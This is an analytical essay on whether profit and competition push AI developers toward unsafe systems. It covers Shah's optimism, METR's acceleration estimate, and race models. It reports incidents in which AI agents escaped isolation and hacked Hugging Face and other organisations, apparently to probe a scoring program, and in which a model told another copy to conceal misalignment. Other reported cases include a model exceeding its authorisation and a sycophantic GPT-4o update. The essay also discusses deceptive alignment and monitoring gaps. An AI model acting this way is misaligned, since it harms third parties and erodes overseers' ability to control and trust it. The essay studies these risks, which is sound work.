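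Both sets of figures come from the companies, and they do not show how much faster the models are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an outside estimate in November. A small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

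The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 if models from other laboratories are included. The underlying index measures performance on tasks that are easy to check, where reinforcement learning helps most. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Employees who used the best internal model reported in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

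Cotra, whose forecast prompted the 2020 exchange, now works at METR. Based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety policy, she thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The blogger thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and considers the result unsurprising.

Customers had not seen the models behind the speed-up. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October and was using them internally, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A laboratory can therefore get a great deal of value from a model, including help building the next one, before the need to sell it creates the pressure for robustness that Shah expected.

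Laboratories still limit what their agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second system flagged around 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated checks and passed about 50 of them to people. Anthropic evidently thinks that its own potential losses, or other people's, justify this expense.

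The company also disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The Business Times' *Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Anthropic considers this a low estimate, because it counted research as capability work if the research served safety and capability equally.

Human supervision also slows agents down. Anthropic's agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The company could get far more work out of the same agents by letting them continue without asking. As the agents become more reliable, the case for this will look steadily stronger, whether or not they have also become more robust.

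Anthropic's evidence that its internal use was safe has not always convinced outsiders. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey and overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. An ordinary customer might have asked for a better argument, but Anthropic did not need one to use its models internally.

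### Cheap experiments and inherited flaws

If an agent runs a bad experiment, the laboratory loses some computing time and perhaps an afternoon of a researcher's time. It can throw away the result and try again. The laboratory can cap this loss as easily as a trading firm caps its own, and it doesn't have to find a buyer in a falling market to do so.

But agents also write code, problems and grading programs used to train later models. A grading program that accepts some kinds of cheating will train the next model to cheat, and that model may then help write the grading programs for its successor. Researchers can rerun one experiment if they find the mistake within a week, but if they find it two models later, they may have to retrain both models and withdraw products from customers.

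The formula for a leaky cap shows how much this could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary failure costs a laboratory $10,000, that one failure in 10,000 passes unnoticed into a later model, and that repairing the damage then costs $1 billion. The expected private loss per failure is

L = 0.9999 × $10,000 + 0.0001 × $1,000,000,000 ≈ $110,000

Over 90% of this expected loss comes from the single failure that gets through. In the trading example, a cap that failed one time in twenty still removed most of the firm's reason to pay for robustness. Here the cap fails much less often, but those failures raise the expected loss elevenfold because each costs so much more than a failure that is contained. A laboratory that understood these odds would have a strong commercial reason to check what its agents pass on.

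The laboratory would have to know the odds, though, and notice the flaw. A bug that makes the next model worse at coding shows up in test scores, and the laboratory will want to fix it. A tendency to hide mistakes might leave the scores unchanged or even improve them. The laboratory would then have little reason to look for the flaw, like the owner of a trading program that profits from harming others.

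This concern has some basis in how current models behave. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR include attempts by Sol to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down the service that ran its isolated training environments. Both cases show that a failure inside a laboratory can spread beyond the experiment where it started, though neither shows a flaw passing from one generation of models to the next.

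Researchers do not yet have good measures of this risk. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data come from capability benchmarks, which may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, or whether people can still oversee the research as it accelerates. They propose that companies track both directly.

### What survives of Shah's objection

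Shah's doubt about trading has held up well. High-Flyer, the closest thing to the reader's imaginary company, approached the frontier by training language models, which its trading business only funded. Trading profit is also a poor signal for teaching a model broad skills, so a trading program still seems unlikely to become transformative AI.

The other part of his objection, that the makers would have to misjudge their system badly, has become much less important, because the makers can see roughly where the research is heading and continue anyway. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the growing dangers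 and asked the industry to slow down on the same weekend that OpenAI published its figures.

Premise 3 is therefore plausible for AI research but not for trading. It is not yet proven, since people still choose research directions at both companies and METR did not think Sol could fully automate the work. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

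The laboratories also differ from the reader's trading company because they pay for internal research with money from customers and investors, who can object to a failure that becomes public. A trading company that funded research from its own profits would answer to fewer people, but DeepSeek's search for $7.4 billion suggests that it might not be able to afford to lead.

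## Whether costly failures would come before a catastrophe

AI laboratories now use their own models for research, and most of the resulting failures cost them little. Premise 4 is that no warning failure will make research done without regard for safety unprofitable before a catastrophe. Shah has argued since 2019 that warnings will come and that developers will act on them, but he never claimed that the warnings would make research unprofitable. A developer can act on a warning and still find the next round of research profitable.

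### Shah's case for optimism

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an August 2019 interview, Shah guessed there was about a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by acting against people. The estimate applied even if longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, made no extra effort to prevent it. It covered only AI systems that pursue aims people never intended, and Shah called it extremely rough.

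Shah's main reason was that he expected progress to be gradual. Weaker systems would fail in smaller ways before any system could fail catastrophically, and researchers would learn from those failures. He knew that pessimists expected researchers to fix the surface problem, redeploy the system and hope for the best. He offered fairness as a counterexample, because a great deal of research followed once people noticed that AI systems were treating some groups unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm.

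The example only partly supports him. Researchers did respond to the warning, but the response didn't require anyone to stop deploying or improving the systems, so it isn't evidence against premise 4.

Shah was particularly confident that people would catch deception early. He thought almost any route to extinction would involve an AI deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught a weaker system trying it first. He also thought developers would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else, though that is not a commercial motive.

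Rohin Shah was much less optimistic about sudden progress. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70%, though he was even less confident in this number than in his others. He also said that studies of how AI researchers deal with problems could change his mind. He later wrote in his newsletter that most of his optimism came from expecting warning signs that researchers would not ignore. He thought people probably disagreed mainly about whether researchers would then solve the problems or apply "a bandaid fix that doesn't scale".

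Robert Wiblin interviewed Shah again for the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 and released the interview in June 2026. By then Shah led AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He still expected to see problems coming, and he still knew of no argument strong enough to make him expect catastrophic misalignment by default. He thought most examples of models lying and scheming did not look much like a competent AI pursuing an ambitious aim of its own. Developers trained models on tasks lasting a week at most, so he expected the models to learn to seek short-term rewards.

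But Shah now described how hard it is for a company to fix anything. A model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, from speed to speaking many languages, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage the others. When a safety problem appears after launch, DeepMind therefore mostly relies on filters outside the model, which are much easier to update. Shah acknowledged that filters can't solve everything. He advised outsiders to think of AI companies as "apathetic" because, although they care about safety, they can make only a few improvements at a time.

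A filter is closer to the patch pessimists predicted in 2019 than to the thorough repair Shah predicted. It may still be the right response to a narrow problem, such as a model that helps people write suicide notes.

### Why a warning rarely makes research unprofitable

A warning failure teaches a firm that failures are likelier or more expensive than it thought. The firm can stop its research, or it can spend more on safety and carry on, and a firm that cares only about profit will choose whichever costs less. In the earlier invented example, the lowest total that the firm can reach for safety spending and expected losses, in millions of dollars, is

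2√(0.10L) − 1

These costs total $19 million if a failure would cost the firm $1 billion. Suppose the firm then learns from a bad failure that the real figure is $100 billion. The total rises only to $199 million, because the firm responds by buying more safety. If the next round of research is worth $1 billion before these costs, the firm still goes ahead. It would stop only if a failure would cost it about $2.5 trillion, twice investors' valuation of OpenAI in November 2026.

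The result depends on how much spending on safety reduces the risk of failure. If precautions did nothing, the firm would still face its initial 10% risk, and the same research would become unprofitable once a failure cost the firm more than $10 billion.

Premise 4, read literally, is therefore fairly easy to defend, as long as developers can spend money to make their systems somewhat safer. Shah could accept it and remain optimistic, because his optimism requires only that warnings lead developers to spend enough on the right things in time. Warnings might not have that effect, for several reasons.

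### Costs that fall on others

A failure can be highly visible and do a lot of damage without costing the developer much. Suppose a software agent destroys the records of 1,000 small businesses, each of which loses $50,000, and the developer refunds each business's $200 subscription. The businesses lose $50 million in total, but the developer loses only $200,000.

We would have evidence against this worry if developers slowed profitable work after failures that mainly hurt other people, especially if they did so before a court or regulator made them. It would be hard to rule out that they were trying to avoid lawsuits or new laws, but the failure would still have served as a warning.

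### Patches

A developer may also fix the symptom because that is cheaper. Suppose a failure would cost it $2 billion, and that it has three options:

| Response | Cost | Chance of another failure | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 10% | $200 million |
| Add a filter | $20 million | 4% | $100 million |
| Retrain the model to remove the cause | $150 million | 1% | $170 million |

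The developer adds the filter, and would retrain the model only if a failure would cost it more than about $4.3 billion. The filter makes failures rarer, so the developer gets fewer reminders that the fault is still there. If the model's successors inherit the fault and can get around the filter, the next failure could be much worse than the first.

One reader of Shah's newsletter thought that machine learning researchers simply tried random fixes until something seemed to help. The reader would be wrong about developers if developers paid to change how they train their models when a filter would have been enough to stop the complaints. A better test is whether the same kind of misbehaviour comes back in later models, even in a new form. It should not if the repair has removed the cause.

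### Deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned system does well in training only because that serves some other aim. It would stop pretending once nobody could prevent it from pursuing that aim, and it might give no warning beforehand, however carefully its developers respond to the failures they see.

Good test results are then weak evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is deceptively aligned. An honest model would pass a set of safety tests 90% of the time, and a deceptive one would always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive rises to 11%. If the tests instead caught half of deceptive models, a pass would lower that chance to about 6%. A pass is therefore reassuring only if the tests would catch a deceptive model more often than they fail an honest one.

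Shah responds that deception is difficult, so the first systems to attempt it should be bad at it. Catching weak models in clumsy attempts would support this view, while finding a skilled deceiver with no clumsy predecessors would be strong evidence against it. A decline in visible deception would not settle the question, for the reason METR gave about cheating.

Developers could tell an honest model from a careful deceiver if they could see why a model behaves as it does. Shah expected in 2019 that more capable systems would be easier to understand because they would use concepts similar to ours. In the later interview, his median guess was that monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it acts would stay useful for another four or five years. But OpenAI found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες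 ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Progress that outruns repairs

Even developers who fix the underlying causes of failures need time to do it. Suppose the first costly failures appear at some level of capability and a catastrophe becomes possible at ten times that level, about 3.3 doublings later. If capability doubles every year, developers have 40 months. If it doubles every four months, they have 13 months, and if it doubles every month, they have just over three. If a thorough repair takes six months, developers could complete six in succession in the first case, two in the second, and none in the third.

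Shah told Wiblin that a huge unexpected jump in capability was unlikely. He argued that progress is smooth relative to the computing power and labour put into it, and a combined measure of benchmark scores that he worked on with Epoch AI showed steady progress since 2020. But he agreed that once AI supplies much of the labour, progress could be smooth in this sense and still be very fast in calendar time, which would matter to a developer that needed six months to finish a repair. Shah expected the speed-up to take years because the first automated researchers would be expensive and inefficient. He was more worried about governance, which he thought might not speed up as much as technical research.

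This worry would weaken if several new models in a row each improved by a predictable amount, failures grew no faster than the models improved, and developers finished repairs before the next model arrived. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before supports the worry, but the estimate is uncertain, and a doubling is far from the one-week leap that Shah feared.

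Shah also made an exception, which his critics could use, for a model's tendency to misbehave. Small changes late in training can alter this tendency a lot from one version to the next, so a new model might be only slightly more capable than the last but much more prone to cause harm.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Something like this happened at OpenAI in April 2025. On 25 April the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and rash decisions. Users complained, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

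OpenAI explained in May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, so it released the model. The reader in 2020 had suggested that a company could train on how long users stay on a platform. Ratings are a similar signal, and here they rewarded behaviour that was bad for the users who gave them.

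The failure mostly harmed users, some of whom got encouragement when they needed to be challenged. OpenAI withdrew one update and kept everything else running. Investors valued the company at $300 billion a month before the withdrawal and at $500 billion by October.

To address the cause as well as the symptom, OpenAI said it would revise its training, test for flattery, and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch. But when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many people missed the old model's warmth that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days.

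### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced some of their safeguards so that the tests would show their full abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. They also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

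Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. METR investigated and thought the agents' main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring program worked. That fits Shah's prediction that models trained on short tasks would chase short-term rewards, but it is less reassuring that the agents broke into other companies to do it.

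OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored some of this work fairly quickly, under tighter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It later wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs and work on customer-facing products continued, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

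The pause is some evidence against the worry that developers ignore harm to others. Much of the damage was to other companies, and OpenAI slowed its research within weeks. But this harm was dramatic and easy to trace, and the agents had compromised OpenAI's systems too. Developers can tolerate a diffuse harm such as flattery much more easily. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California later sued the company over what the state said were 80 incidents, so OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful.

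The breach was also only part of the reason for the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Early evidence had suggested that Astra might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI was therefore acting partly to prevent a loss it had not yet suffered, which is better than we would expect if, as premise 4 implies, firms wait for failures to hurt them.

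### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic had similar problems that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The incidents went back as far as April, so the public learned of some of them months later. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into bore the direct cost. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said that it had halted external tests of its models' cyberattack abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These pauses affected only part of its training. According to InfoCom, Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that this decision was independent of any safety incidents. The delay is therefore weak evidence that failures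 made Anthropic slow down, though it is good evidence that a leading developer can afford a six-week delay.

### The September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI's August repairs soon failed. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it used teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found ways to escape isolation and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it restarted. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

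Customers would hardly have noticed the pause. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days after it began, and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. A company can keep selling its existing models while training is stopped, so a short pause has little effect on current revenue, though the company may lose revenue later if its next models are late.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave it as an example of a model the company was holding back.

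This is the best recorded example of a developer finding a fault before release and giving up revenue because of it. The lost revenue was probably modest. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI advertised as nearly matching Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price, came out the day after the report. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, about seven weeks after the newspaper's story, with stricter safeguards for risky requests, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026).

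| Failure | Who bore the cost | What the developer stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users | The update | Permanently |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Hugging Face, four other services and OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August |
| Breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 | Three outside organisations | External cyberattack tests; riskier training environments | Several weeks |
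| Unauthorised internet access, September 2026 | Mainly OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its authority in tests | OpenAI | The planned release | Still held back on 18 November |

### Causes or patches?

The July and September incidents look like the recurrence pessimists predicted. In both, a model in a research environment gained access that OpenAI had tried to block. A separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

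Most of the repairs concerned containment. OpenAI cut its frontier training off from the live internet and expanded its monitoring. It also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds (IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). These measures limit what a misbehaving model can do but don't make it less likely to misbehave.

OpenAI also worked on the inclination itself. It said in August that it was improving its training rewards to discourage cheating and unsafe behaviour, and training models to be more honest about what they had done. This goes beyond a patch, so it gives Shah's view some support. But the company wrote in November that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depended heavily on isolation. Developers are therefore working on the cause but have not yet fixed it, and they are training more capable models in the meantime.

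The incidents offer some reassurance about deceptive alignment. These models misbehaved in detectable ways long before anyone thought they could take over the world, which is roughly what Shah predicted. But we can't tell from the record whether any model misbehaved without getting caught. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a review it began after the Hugging Face breach. Much of that activity might have gone undetected if the breach had not prompted OpenAI to look for it.

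### Revenue and valuation

OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The third quarter, from July to September, included the Hugging Face breach and almost all of the pause in OpenAI's training. The company's adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but it was already losing about that much before the incidents.

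Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, compared with $852 billion in March. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion, but lowered its target because of growing doubts about the industry's spending on infrastructure, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026) reports that potential investors in Anthropic were discussing a valuation of $1.2 to $1.3 trillion for its planned share sale, down from $1.5 trillion. It also mentions a slump in AI shares and possible obstacles to building data centres.

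Safety incidents may have contributed to these lower figures, since both companies had them and incidents can make the public less willing to accept data centres. Nobody has separated their effect from that of other causes. But even if incidents caused the whole $150 billion gap between OpenAI's valuation and the one it hoped for, its valuation would still have risen by about $400 billion since March.

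### Noticing, paying and stopping

These events support three conclusions to very different degrees. The first is that people noticed the failures, as they did in every case we know of, although Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI knew who was responsible.

Failures also cost developers money. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models being monitored, and said that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays". Its revenue and adjusted operating loss imply that it spent about $20.9 billion in the third quarter, or $227 million a day. As a crude upper limit, the September pause would have directly cost $2.5 billion, or 0.2% of OpenAI's November valuation, if everything the company spent during those 11 days had been wasted. The real waste was surely much smaller, because the company kept serving customers.

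That limit does not include any competitive position a developer may lose to its rivals. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause when it argued in November for common safety standards. The company evidently thought this disadvantage was substantial, though it also had an interest in saying so.

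There is no good evidence for the third conclusion, that investment in capability became unprofitable. OpenAI restarted its training each time. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes that month as one of the busiest yet for new frontier models, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all releasing flagships within ten days. Anthropic also cut the price of its top model by 20%. The failures so far have therefore not refuted premise 4, though a much more expensive one could still come before any catastrophe.

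Shah's view has also held up, because the warnings did lead developers to spend more on safety and to ask for better evidence of it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A rigorous safety case would come close to a robustness guarantee. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and resumed training three days later.

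## What competition between developers adds

Premise 5 is that no other force reverses the result. Competition between developers is worth considering first because it is itself a commercial force, and a firm would face it even without courts, insurers or regulators.

In the earlier example, a company's owners had $10 billion to lose, and its next year of research would earn $1 billion unless it ended in catastrophe. The research was profitable when the chance of catastrophe was 1%. If the chance is 20%, the company expects to gain $0.8 billion and lose $2 billion, so it stops.

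Now suppose a rival will do the same research anyway, and a catastrophe would ruin both companies whoever caused it. The company then expects to lose the $2 billion whether or not it takes part. If joining gets it half of the $1 billion when all goes well, it gains $0.4 billion on average. Even if a second project raised the chance of catastrophe to 22%, joining would bring in $0.39 billion on average and add only $0.2 billion to the expected loss. Each company therefore does better by going ahead if it expects the other to, even though both would be better off if neither did the research.

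Rivalry can therefore keep research going even when the danger is so great that a profit-seeking firm without rivals would stop. This route to transformative AI does not depend on premise 2, since neither company's losses are capped.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

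A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company in a winner-take-all market might have an e close to 1 even without hostility, because its owners can lose no more than their investment, whether a rival or a disaster destroys the company.

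The only drawback of precautions in this model is that they slow a team down, so a team without rivals would choose total safety. All of the danger comes from the race, whereas in the earlier formula for a single firm, p(s)L + s, it came from the firm saving money on precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If they all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε faces two effects:

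1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ.
2. Its AI is more dangerous by ε, which matters only if it wins, so it loses ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(en)

or total safety if μ is at least en. With μ = 2 and e = 1, five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to 20%.

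If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams can therefore choose more safety, and the most capable team always wins.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second-best team. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is roughly the payoff it would get. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). The leader therefore can't raise its safety above Δ/e without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake.

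The formulas give these risks of disaster when e is 1:

| μ | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

A high μ means skill matters much more than skimping on safety, so teams have less reason to skimp. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception in the table is when μ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

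Later work qualifies the surprising finding that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states racing for a dangerous military technology and found that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. According to another paper's summary of an earlier version, openness reduces risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

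### More firms and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to end in doom. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

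They also found that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until the market reaches a critical size, above which they race even though they expect to lose. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so they might as well try to win. The example of the two companies follows the same reasoning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reached a similar result with a different kind of model, taken from the theory of investment timing, and called the conditions under which firms race despite expecting to lose the "suicide region".

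Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical size, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because firms put some of them into safety, but when there are more firms than that, they increase the danger. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire if only a few developers were competing.

Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of firms. In that model, the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Whether a race between many developers is worse than a race between two therefore depends on the model's assumptions. The papers' results are more consistent on the move from one developer to two, which can create a danger that a lone developer would have had reason to avoid.

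### How much the race adds

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate the incentive to be first from a profit-seeking laboratory's other reasons to hurry. Gan's model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three.

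Going slower gives safety research time to catch up, but it also means living longer with the dangerous systems that already exist. Gan writes V for the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total danger, after allowing for both effects. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if V is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount later earnings. κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. If a common rule set a single pace to maximise the laboratories' joint profit, they would accept the delay whenever V was at least r.

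With Gan's numbers, r is 0.25% a month and the racing threshold is about 8.3%. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that. Another 0.5 points is there because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest to be first.

The racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If arriving early brought no market advantage, but each laboratory still ignored two thirds of the danger it caused, the chance would be 12%. If each counted all the danger it caused but still competed to be first, the chance would be 33%. Competition and ignored danger each make the other's effect worse, so there is no single correct way to divide the 69-point difference in risk between them. Gan averages over the two orders in which they could be removed and attributes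 65% of the difference to competition.

These results do not measure the actual danger, because the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest explains only 44% of the difference.

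The pattern still partly supports Shah. Laboratories that cared only about their own profits would slow down enormously if they expected a catastrophe to ruin them and could act together. Shah was right that catastrophe is bad for developers too, but rivalry can stop them from acting on that. Even the common rule leaves a 6% risk, because it is based on the laboratories' interests and leaves out everyone else's losses.

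One laboratory cannot achieve much by slowing down alone. If it adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can convincingly commit to caution, because they expect its competitors to slow down too.

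### When safety costs little performance

A race does less harm if the safest product is also the best one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined how much depends on this. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

A developer uses computing power Xₚ for performance, p, and Xₛ for safety, s. It avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s), which is 90% when s = 9. A and B set how productive the computing power is, while α and β set how quickly returns diminish. The *safety tax*, what a developer gives up to make its system safe, depends on θ. When θ is high, better performance makes safety much harder to achieve.

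Suppose α and β are each 0.5, and a developer that starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster doubles its spending on both. If θ is 0, s is multiplied by about 1.41 and the chance rises to 93%. If θ is 2, s is multiplied by about 0.71 and the chance falls to 86%, even though the developer spends twice as much on safety.

When θ is low enough, even closely matched developers stay safe, because cutting corners on safety gains them little or nothing. When θ is high, developers are more tempted to cut corners the more closely matched they are. A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes disaster very unlikely in this model, because nobody else can keep up and the developer can be careful without losing its lead.

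Jensen and colleagues suggest that the safety tax may be low for self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that was not both capable and safe. This is close to Shah's original position. But Jensen and colleagues note that the tax reappears when a company decides where its cars may drive. Waymo's experience on freeways fits this, because a service that covers more kinds of road is more useful, but its cars encounter more situations that their software cannot handle.

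Market pressure can also favour safety when buyers choose between products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the standard economic argument that buyers who know how safe each product is will refuse the unsafe ones or pay less for them. A company with a long future also has to protect its reputation and avoid lawsuits. In Tsoy's model, competition between client firms similarly led them to spend more on safety than was best for the industry as a whole.

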